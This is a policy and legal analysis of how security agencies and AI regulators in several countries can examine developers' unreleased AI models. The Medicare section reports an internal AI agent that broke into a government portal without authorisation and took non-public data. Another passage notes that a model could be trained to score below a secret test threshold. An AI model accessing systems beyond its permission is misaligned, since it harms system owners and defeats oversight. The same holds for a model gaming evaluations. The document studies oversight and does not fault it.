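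Mosley (2013), in *Redacted Amended Further Reasons for Order*, called this advice a "bald assertion of legitimacy". He was the judge who had issued a new kind of warrant in January 2009, concerning two Canadian citizens about to travel, after CSIS persuaded him that the interception would take place entirely from within Canada. The court learned more after the watchdog for Canada's signals intelligence agency published its 2012–13 annual report. Mosley held that CSIS had breached its duty of candour by not telling the court that it would also ask allies for help, and that its general power to investigate threats did not authorise it to have foreign agencies intercept Canadians' communications.

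Since 2015 judges have been able to authorise CSIS's threat investigations abroad, so CSIS can seek a warrant in such a case, but it would still need a threat to investigate. If it only wanted to know how Cohere's next model was progressing, it could not ask an ally under its threat mandate, and Section 16(2) would stop it from using its foreign intelligence mandate. If CSE asked an ally, the request would almost certainly count as an activity directed at a Canadian company.

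In evidence in the Canadian litigation, James Abbott, then a senior official at the signals agency, described a long-standing agreement under which each allied agency treats the citizens of the others as its own when it applies its domestic law. He acknowledged that each agency remained free to use the information it collected to pursue its own national interest. The agreement makes circular exchange less likely, but his description mentioned citizens and not companies. Even if it covers companies, a developer could hardly enforce an agreement between intelligence agencies.

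Australia has the most direct statutory rule. ASIS and ASD need the same authorisation to ask an ally, expressly or by implication, to spy on an Australian person as they need to do it themselves. The minister must also have approved the foreign authority as a partner. None of the grounds for authorisation covers a company's ordinary research, so ASD could not lawfully ask an ally to follow an Australian developer's progress. An implied request may be hard to prove, though, if the two agencies have worked together for decades and each knows what information the other wants.

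#### Reports that nobody requested

A ban on asking a partner for information does not settle how an agency must treat a report the partner sends unasked. The 2020 German judgment comes closest to addressing this. It requires the legislature to specify how far the BND may receive and use intelligence on particular people when there are signs that a foreign service obtained it from domestic German communications. No such provision existed at the time, so the court did not decide what it would have to contain.

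The mandate would not necessarily bar the BND from receiving such a report. The notes to the July draft cite AI developments as an example of what could endanger Germany's economic or social structures. An allied assessment of AI abroad would fit the BND's task, even if a few pages compared foreign models with one from Heidelberg.

In France, the CNCTR has no access to information from foreign services, so if the BND sent the DGSI a report on Mistral, the commission could not ask to read it. If the DGSI then used the report to justify tapping an engineer's phone, the CNCTR could assess the reasons in the DGSI's request but not the report behind them. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that national law must guard against states using requests to foreign services to get around their own rules. The CNCTR has little chance of noticing if French services do this, because it cannot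 see what they receive.

Canada's CSIS could keep an unrequested report under its threat mandate only if keeping it was strictly necessary. Australia's ASD has looser privacy rules, so it could keep and share such a report more freely.

Allied services that supply information usually require the recipient to ask before passing it on, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht described this as the BND's own practice. If an agency learned from an ally that a domestic developer had a dangerous unreleased model, it might therefore be unable to tell the ministry responsible for AI. In Germany, some argue that the BND should be allowed to act against threats itself because it cannot always give an ally's information to the police. Schantz rejects this argument because a foreign service's conditions cannot change which German authority is responsible.

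## What AI institutes and regulators in the four countries may see

A government can also learn about a developer's models by having a public body test them or receive reports on them. The company knows what it is disclosing, and nobody needs a warrant. How much the government learns depends on whether the body can compel access when a company refuses, and whether it may share its findings with an intelligence service.

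### The national bodies

| Country | Body | Parent | Own power to demand an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | INESIA | Defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) under the Prime Minister, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | None |
| Germany | BSI for security testing, Federal Network Agency for most of the EU AI Act | Interior ministry and economics ministry | None for the largest models, which the European Commission supervises |
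| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None so far |

All four governments therefore need a developer's consent for one of their own institutes to test a model before release. The British institute needs it too. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British rules.

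France's institute is the closest to the security services. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, opened on 31 January 2025. It is a partnership with no legal personality of its own, and its members are the national measurement laboratory LNE, the computer science institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government data science unit that helps regulators examine online platforms. LNE describes INESIA's purpose as ensuring national security in AI and building public trust (LNE 2025).

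The SGDSN, which coordinates security policy for the Prime Minister, leads INESIA, France's AI testing institute, with the economy ministry. The organisation chart in the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* also includes ANSSI, with 696 staff at the end of 2024, and the GIC, with 302. The GIC carries out wiretaps for the intelligence services, though neither it nor ANSSI is an intelligence service. Having INESIA and the GIC under the same secretariat makes contact between officials easy, but it doesn't give the DGSI a right to INESIA's results.

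A 2023 defence law does give ANSSI one compulsory source of information. Software publishers must notify it of significant vulnerabilities in their products and of break-ins that could significantly affect them. Mistral might have to report a theft of model weights under this rule, but not a surprisingly good test result.

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have let a minister demand records from AI companies, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Cohere promised to keep working with the institute in return for the government's investment. That promise gives officials some leverage until they have paid in full, but it binds only Cohere.

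Germany has divided the work between existing authorities. The BSI examines AI systems for security weaknesses, and the government chose the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, as its main authority for the EU AI Act. The Act reserves supervision of the most capable models for the European Commission, whose AI Office does this work, so the strongest legal demands on both Mistral and a German developer come from the EU.

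### What developers must tell the European AI Office

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Large 4 probably exceeds this threshold, because the 3,800 Nvidia processors that Mistral used for it could perform that many operations in roughly one to three months, depending on their generation and how efficiently they ran. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model of this size from these duties.

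The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. It is the earliest compulsory notice of a new model in any of the four countries, though it may contain little beyond the model's size.

The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft, and keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. The documentation covers the model's design, its training process, the computing used and the evaluation results. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains in much more detail how to comply. Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have signed it. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

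Under the Code, a developer of such a model gives the AI Office two main documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which explains how the company assesses risk. It must include the company's estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. The second is a Model Report, which is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the model's capabilities, how the company has trained and used it, including to develop other models, and why the company thinks the risks are acceptable.

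The framework's forecast and the Model Report's account of internal use come close to what a government would want to know about research progress. But the company makes the forecast itself and may give a wide range of dates. The Model Report arrives only when the company is ready to sell, by which time its staff may have used the model for months.

#### Models that stay inside the company

The Act is less clear about a developer's duties to the AI Office for a model that it never sells. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper read the "own use" wording as a sign that internal deployment can trigger the rules, because the main exception covers only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. They also note that the key boundaries are still untested.

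The Act's preamble would leave out models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If Mistral used an unreleased model only to write code and run experiments, its lawyers could cite the first passage to argue that the model is exempt, and the AI Office could cite the second to argue that it is not.

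Even if the AI Office won that argument, it might not receive much. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for an internal model is the general framework, not a detailed Model Report. A developer must reassess a model whose capabilities have changed materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. If an internal model improves a little every week, its developer might never consider a change worth reporting.

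#### Serious incidents

Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds deadlines for a first report, which run from the time the developer learns that its model was involved:

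| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

According to Kwon and Casper, the reporting duty applies throughout a model's life, so it can cover incidents during training or internal use. This makes it the firmest of the European duties for unreleased models, although it produces information only after something has gone wrong.

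#### What is in force

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, including through its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

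As of December 2026, the AI Office therefore has stronger legal powers to learn about Mistral's models than INESIA does. French officials who want an evaluation that Mistral opposes would do best to persuade Brussels to order it.

### Confidentiality and the exclusion of national security

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they learn confidential, especially trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for their work. The EU treaties also bind EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts.

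The Act has no express rule on whether the AI Office may or must pass a developer's reports to intelligence services. Article 78 preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could probably alert a government to an imminent danger. Sending every Model Report to the BND would be much harder to justify, because the AI Office collects those reports under the Act in order to supervise the models.

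The EU has no spy service of its own. Its intelligence centre analyses what national services choose to contribute. In France, the SGDSN is the contact for the centre's unit on hybrid threats, such as sabotage and disinformation. No rule in the AI Act requires the AI Office to supply information to the centre.

Article 2(3) of the Act preserves the member states' responsibility for national security and excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If Mistral built a system solely for the French armed forces, the AI Office would not be entitled to a report on it, though the underlying general-purpose model could still be covered. Because of the exclusion, the Act also leaves in place national laws under which authorities share information with intelligence services. The Act has no rule on sharing incident reports with those services, so once a national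 authority holds a copy, whether they can see it depends mainly on national law.

### From the regulator to the intelligence service

German law contains the clearest duty to pass information on. Section 18 of the BfV Act, which applies until the 2026 reform takes effect, requires federal authorities to tell the BfV, without being asked, about facts that indicate espionage or violent extremism. If the Federal Network Agency received a report that a foreign service had stolen a Heidelberg company's model weights, it would have to inform the BfV. Article 78 would be a weak reason to refuse, since it allows for existing duties to share. The duty would not cover a report that the company's next model was unusually capable, because that would not indicate espionage or violent extremism.

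The BfV may also ask other authorities for information, but only if it needs that information for its tasks, so its mandate limits these requests too. The BSI may support the BfV and the BND where this is necessary to prevent or investigate activities that target or use information technology. The July draft of the reform would have made some of this sharing with the BND compulsory.

In France, Article L863-2 of the Internal Security Code gives administrative authorities broad discretion to pass information to an intelligence service, on their own initiative or at its request, even if the information is otherwise secret by law. The information must be strictly necessary for the service's work and help to defend or promote the country's fundamental interests.

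This provision could let ANSSI tell the DGSI what it learned from testing a Mistral model, since scientific and economic interests are among those the services protect. It is less certain that the provision covers Inria and LNE, which are research and testing bodies, not ordinary government departments. The DGSI would still have to explain why it strictly needed the information, but the CNCTR would not give an opinion in advance because no covert technique is involved. This route has the fewest legal obstacles of those by which a French intelligence service could learn about a willing developer's unreleased model.

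In Canada, the *Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act* allows federal institutions to give information to CSIS, CSE and other listed bodies. The disclosure must not affect anyone's privacy more than is reasonably necessary, and the information must contribute to the recipient's work on activities that undermine the security of Canada. These activities include conduct that threatens people's lives or security, which is a broader description than the four threats in the CSIS Act.

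The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of a federal department, so the department could use this Act to report that someone was misusing a model to prepare an attack, but it would not have to. If the information was only that Cohere's next model had done well in tests, the department would have trouble identifying an activity that undermines Canada's security. CSIS could not keep the test results under its threat mandate unless that was strictly necessary.

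Of the four countries, Australia places the fewest restrictions on bodies that share information with intelligence agencies. The Privacy Act exempts disclosures of personal information to ASIO, ASIS and ASD, and test results usually contain no personal information. No statute specific to the AI Safety Institute requires it to share its results with an intelligence agency or forbids it from doing so. Companies may volunteer information about a cyber incident to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official who leads the government's response. The Cyber Security Act 2024 limits later use of that information to listed purposes, which include the functions of intelligence agencies.

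A developer that voluntarily lets an institute test its model can try to fill these gaps with a contract. The contract might allow the institute to warn other agencies of a serious danger but not to circulate the full results. A company with no legal duty to cooperate is in a strong position to demand such a clause, and an institute known for passing information to intelligence services would probably get fewer models to test.

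### The breach of the Medicare portal

A breach in 2026 showed how little the Australian government may learn when a developer is slow to report. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament in November.

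OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

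OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public about security flaws. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. According to Information Age, the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

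Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI itself recorded what had happened. A duty to report promptly could have shortened only the remaining 29 or so. The EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have required a first report by 17 August at the latest, if the incident counted as serious. The company could have argued that it did not, because no patient data were affected. Australia's existing duties to report cyber incidents fall on the operator of the attacked system, in this case Services Australia, which did not know about the attack.

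OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that the company should have responded better.

### What Australia plans to change

A parliamentary committee on AI made the first proposals in a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to let companies train new models in Australia only if they gave the country's security agencies an early look at them. It also wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory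 reporting of similar incidents.

Meanwhile, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the government's own response, and ASD took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations, but did not publish the full report.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends that the government explore secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements with frontier AI companies. A government specialist on such a placement could learn far more about a developer's research than from an incident report, but only with the company's agreement. The review also recommends encouraging these companies to do research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over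 them. It recommends only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting system with deadlines.

Albanese went further on the same day. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government would create a regulator and set binding standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refused. The government is also considering making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model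 from causing harm.

If Parliament passes these measures, the AI Safety Institute will no longer depend entirely on consent, and Australia will have a compulsory power that the French and Canadian institutes lack. This power would apply mainly to American companies, because Australia has no frontier developer of its own. The announcement did not settle whether evaluation would take place before release or extend to models that a company only uses internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one, so a law limited to models on sale would not cover the incident that prompted it.

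The announced plan gives ASIO, ASIS and ASD no direct access to developers. They might receive evaluation results from the institute or the regulator, depending on the new law's information-sharing rules. The committee's idea of early access for security agencies would be a much larger change, but the government's announcement did not adopt it. Early access would also work only for companies that wanted to train models in Australia. The committee's final report in November supports developing the capacity for this training and attaching conditions to it, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

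None of this was law on 6 December 2026. In July, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* set out planned AI standards that originally dealt largely with data centres' use of electricity and water. The new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department is drafting the standards. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the legislation was expected to reach Parliament in early 2027. Until then, a developer whose agent breaks into another Australian system has no specific duty under federal AI law to tell the government.

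## Access by security agencies in the United States and Britain

Security agencies in the United States can already examine AI models early, as Australia's parliamentary committee wanted security agencies to do, but only if the developer agrees. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in examining advanced AI models before release. None of the arrangements in Germany, France, Canada or Australia gives an intelligence agency as much access to a domestic developer's unreleased work.

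### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks, in consultation with White House advisers and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST.

The first task was to develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

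The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model in development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The company can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not the public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners or specify whether the government's access ends when theirs begins. Officials could therefore have a model for much longer than a month before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI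 and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

No company has to take part. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance and contains no penalty for refusing. But it also gives companies little protection, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose model the NSA kept for 40 days would have to rely on a contract or another law.

A company's consent also removes a legal obstacle for the NSA. Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs American intelligence agencies, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons" and restricts what the agencies may collect about them, but it allows collection with the consent of the person concerned. The NSA would find it very hard to justify breaking into an American laboratory to copy an unreleased model, but it can accept the model from the company.

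A related presidential memorandum of 5 June gives security agencies a second means of access to AI companies. It directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to help companies protect their data centres and technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this help could include joint testing and research. The Service also expects companies that join the voluntary framework to face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The NSA might learn more about a developer's progress from these conversations than from the tests.

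### A framework that the White House has not published

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August, and that those companies agreed to the arrangement.

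Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the US framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, is among the most capable available and poses a national security risk. The last two conditions are not clearly defined. During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Because the framework excludes open models, Mistral could release a model like Large 4 without any review if France copied it.

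The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is more evidence of talks between the NSA and developers than of regular access. In May, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA had been testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic was holding back from full release because of its hacking abilities. According to Defense One (2026), an NSA official spoke publicly in August of many conversations with frontier companies but did not disclose whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased system.

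### The undisclosed-models loophole

A company can avoid the order's review without refusing anything by reserving a model for its own staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supports the order and wants it to go further.

The loophole exists because, under the order, government access starts shortly before a planned release to outsiders. If no release is planned, access never starts. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Staff use a new model for research while engineers make it safer and cheaper to run for customers. If a company released its model to partners after two months and gave the government the full 30 days, its own staff would still have had the model a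 month before the government did. Some developers fall entirely outside this access, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and has never released a model.

The order does let companies ask whether a model "under development" is covered, which could involve officials earlier, but it is unclear whether officials would test the model to answer. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, rather than early versions. In practice, the framework therefore seems to leave the loophole open, and perhaps widen it.

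The institute proposes three possible remedies:

- Officials could interpret the existing framework to include any model that matches or exceeds the company's best on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development.
- The President could require leading companies to give agencies such as the NSA access as soon as a model reaches that level.
- Companies could report regularly, for example every month, on their best undisclosed models, including test scores and the computing power those models use.

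Monthly reports would come closest to giving officials visibility, because they could follow a developer's progress over time. Access to a single model gives them much more detail, but only about that model. The mandatory option would need a legal basis, which the institute does not identify. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, notes that an executive order can impose new duties on companies only by using powers that a statute already grants. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, as one possible basis. President Biden used that Act in a 2023 order to require reports on the largest training runs, but those reports went to the Commerce Department, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

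### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed how much pressure it could put on a developer. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Fable is a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could get around the models' safeguards, and officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models.

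The ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including its trusted partners. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed specific partners access, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. De Mooy puts the length of the shutdown at 19 days.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial reprieve, but only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Adam Conner, who also wrote *The Many Open Questions*, describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses.

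In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. The administration's allies deny that this earlier dispute influenced the export controls, and Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

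OpenAI's compliance is good evidence that a government request influences companies, but OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear to comply. Just Security argues that large developers also gain from a close partnership with the White House, since they help write rules that smaller competitors have not seen. OpenAI has itself called for mandatory evaluations.

Export controls are a poor way to obtain information. They stopped Anthropic from distributing two named models but did not require it to tell the government about any others. Reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing any controls. Anthropic's foreign staff might therefore have been free to use a more capable model than the one the government had just barred them from.

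### The task force under the intelligence director

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force that Trump called the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. A week earlier, Trump said AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

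The task force's announced job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations. By mid-October it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). The task force gives intelligence agencies no new right to a developer's models or records. But the official who oversees the agencies now has a regular reason to talk to AI companies, and a regulator with powers to investigate those companies also sits on the task force.

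### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has given the main role to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like its French, Canadian and Australian counterparts, it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

AISI nevertheless has close ties to the security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. These links make it easy for a warning about a dangerous model to reach the right people in government, but they don't give GCHQ its own right to demand a company's model.

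Companies appear to give AISI useful access. Transformer notes that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither company's lists any found by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. AISI's findings are evidence of serious testing around the time of release, but they do not show that it can follow models that companies use only internally.

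Most of these models are American, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the question of whether agencies may monitor a domestic developer also arises in Britain. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ may act for the country's economic well-being only in relation to the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands, so it could not use that purpose to monitor a London laboratory's research. The Act's national security purpose has no such geographical limit, but GCHQ would have to show why the research affected national security.

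Some other democracies require AI companies to report to civilian bodies. In the EU, these reports go to the European AI Office. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to report on their risk management to the science ministry.

### Who should examine the models

The American government was divided over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should lead. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI then took the announcement down because of "sensitivity" at the White House. Officials cited by Lawfare called the conflict between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight". The June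 order settled part of the conflict by letting the NSA's director decide which models are covered and giving Commerce only a consultative role.

Supporters of the NSA's role point to its expertise. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. The America First Policy Institute argues that the government needs early warning, because a foreign state that stole an undisclosed model could attack American systems with better tools than their defenders had, and the government might not even know that the model existed. Security agencies also hold secrets that make some tests possible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites classified data for assessing chemical and biological risks, and notes that the government's nuclear security agency already evaluates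 Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for civil liberties, doubts that the chosen agencies can still do the job. CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, the NSA's leadership was purged for political reasons in 2025, and the Treasury knows banking security but not AI. These are reasons to rebuild the agencies at least as much as to exclude them. CAISI had experience of testing models before the order, so giving it a secondary role was a loss of expertise.

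Secrecy has drawn objections from both left and right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), opposed "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's policy. A White House official replied that unclassified information need not be broadcast to everyone, but that does not justify leaving developers to guess whether the rules apply to them.

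The case for keeping the tests secret is stronger, since a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to score below the threshold. De Mooy accepts this and considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle. She notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, with classified methods of assessment. She also wants a fixed time limit, after which a company may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

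Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, testified to a House subcommittee two days after Trump signed the order. He described decades in which agencies relied on secret interpretations of the law to spy on Americans unconstitutionally (Guariglia 2026, in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). An older programme, Shamrock, closely resembles the present arrangement. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies voluntarily gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, but the companies' consent did not protect the people who sent them.

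An AI model is not a collection of private messages, and testing one need not involve anybody's data, but the NSA might also use the models it examines. Himes wants it to have the best hacking tools, which is a different aim from checking whether a company's model is dangerous. Guariglia fears that such models will make mass surveillance much easier. An agency that gets a model early for testing may also want to keep it for its own operations, and the restrictions on use that the order promises depend on a framework that the public cannot read.

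The same conflict arises when testing reveals a weakness in widely used software. The NSA can report the weakness so that the supplier can fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Guariglia cites EternalBlue, an attack method that the NSA developed and kept secret until others obtained and used it. He argues that AI strengthens the case for disclosure because it helps others find the same weaknesses sooner. The June order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse that includes the NSA to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities, but it does not bar the NSA from keeping secret any that it finds.

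CSET's proposal would meet some of these objections. Security agencies would contribute intelligence and technical help, while a civilian body such as CAISI would receive companies' sensitive information and pass on what other agencies needed. CSET also warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad. The America First Policy Institute proposes monthly reports that would go to CAISI among others, so its position is closer to CSET's than it might appear from the argument over the NSA.

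Neither proposal would by itself limit what a President could do with the information. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. Conner wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. He warns that without such rules, an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the opposition.

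## One imaginary AI company under the four legal systems

Suppose a company called Meridel has 400 staff and develops AI models. It sells an older model through a public chatbot and reserves its best one for its own researchers. Since they began using it, the time Meridel needs to develop each new model has fallen from six months to three. Only insiders know this. A government would learn more about Meridel's research from that change than from any test of the chatbot, so it is a useful test of what an intelligence agency could find out.

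Meridel, an imaginary AI company, could exist under German, French, Canadian or Australian law. In each version, its offices, servers and managers are in the country where it is incorporated, and most of its engineers are citizens of that country. Germany's old statutes still applied on 6 December 2026 because the reform that the Bundestag passed in November had not taken effect. Some details of the reform given here come from the July draft, and the Bundestag may have changed them.

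### Case 1: the government only wants to know how far the research has come

Nobody has threatened Meridel or stolen anything from it. A minister has read that AI is speeding up AI research and asks the intelligence agencies whether this is happening at Meridel.

Neither German service could use covert means to find out how fast Meridel is. The BND gathers information about foreign countries and must filter out the data of domestic companies, and the BfV needs a threat before it can use such means. The reform would not change the BND's position. According to BDI, Section 3 of the July draft names the domestic and European economy, science and the supply of critical technologies as possible targets of a significant threat. But the draft lists the economy as something to protect, and the BND's task is still to gather information about other countries. Schantz doubts that a threat to the economy,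 or one involving AI, always has the international dimension that the constitution requires. The BND could, however, study how a faster laboratory in China might affect Meridel.

In France, the DGSI could ask the Prime Minister for permission to intercept the managers' messages, citing France's major scientific interests. The wording of the Internal Security Code covers such a request, but the Constitutional Council's 2015 decision weighs against granting it, because it allows covert techniques only to preserve public order and prevent offences. On the better reading, the Prime Minister should refuse, but no published decision settles the point. If the Prime Minister agreed, four months of the managers' messages would very probably reveal the three-month figure.

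The answer is clearest under Canadian law. A minister may not ask CSIS for foreign intelligence on a Canadian corporation, CSE may not direct its activities at one, and CSIS has no threat to investigate under Section 12. The Federal Court's 2012 ruling also prevents the obvious workaround of naming Meridel in a warrant that is officially about someone else.

Australian law reaches the same result through its definitions. ASIO may seek a foreign intelligence warrant to collect information about an Australian company only if it suspects the company of acting for a foreign power. ASIS and ASD collect intelligence on people and organisations abroad. ASIO could ask Meridel to explain what the company needs to protect from spies, but Meridel could decline.

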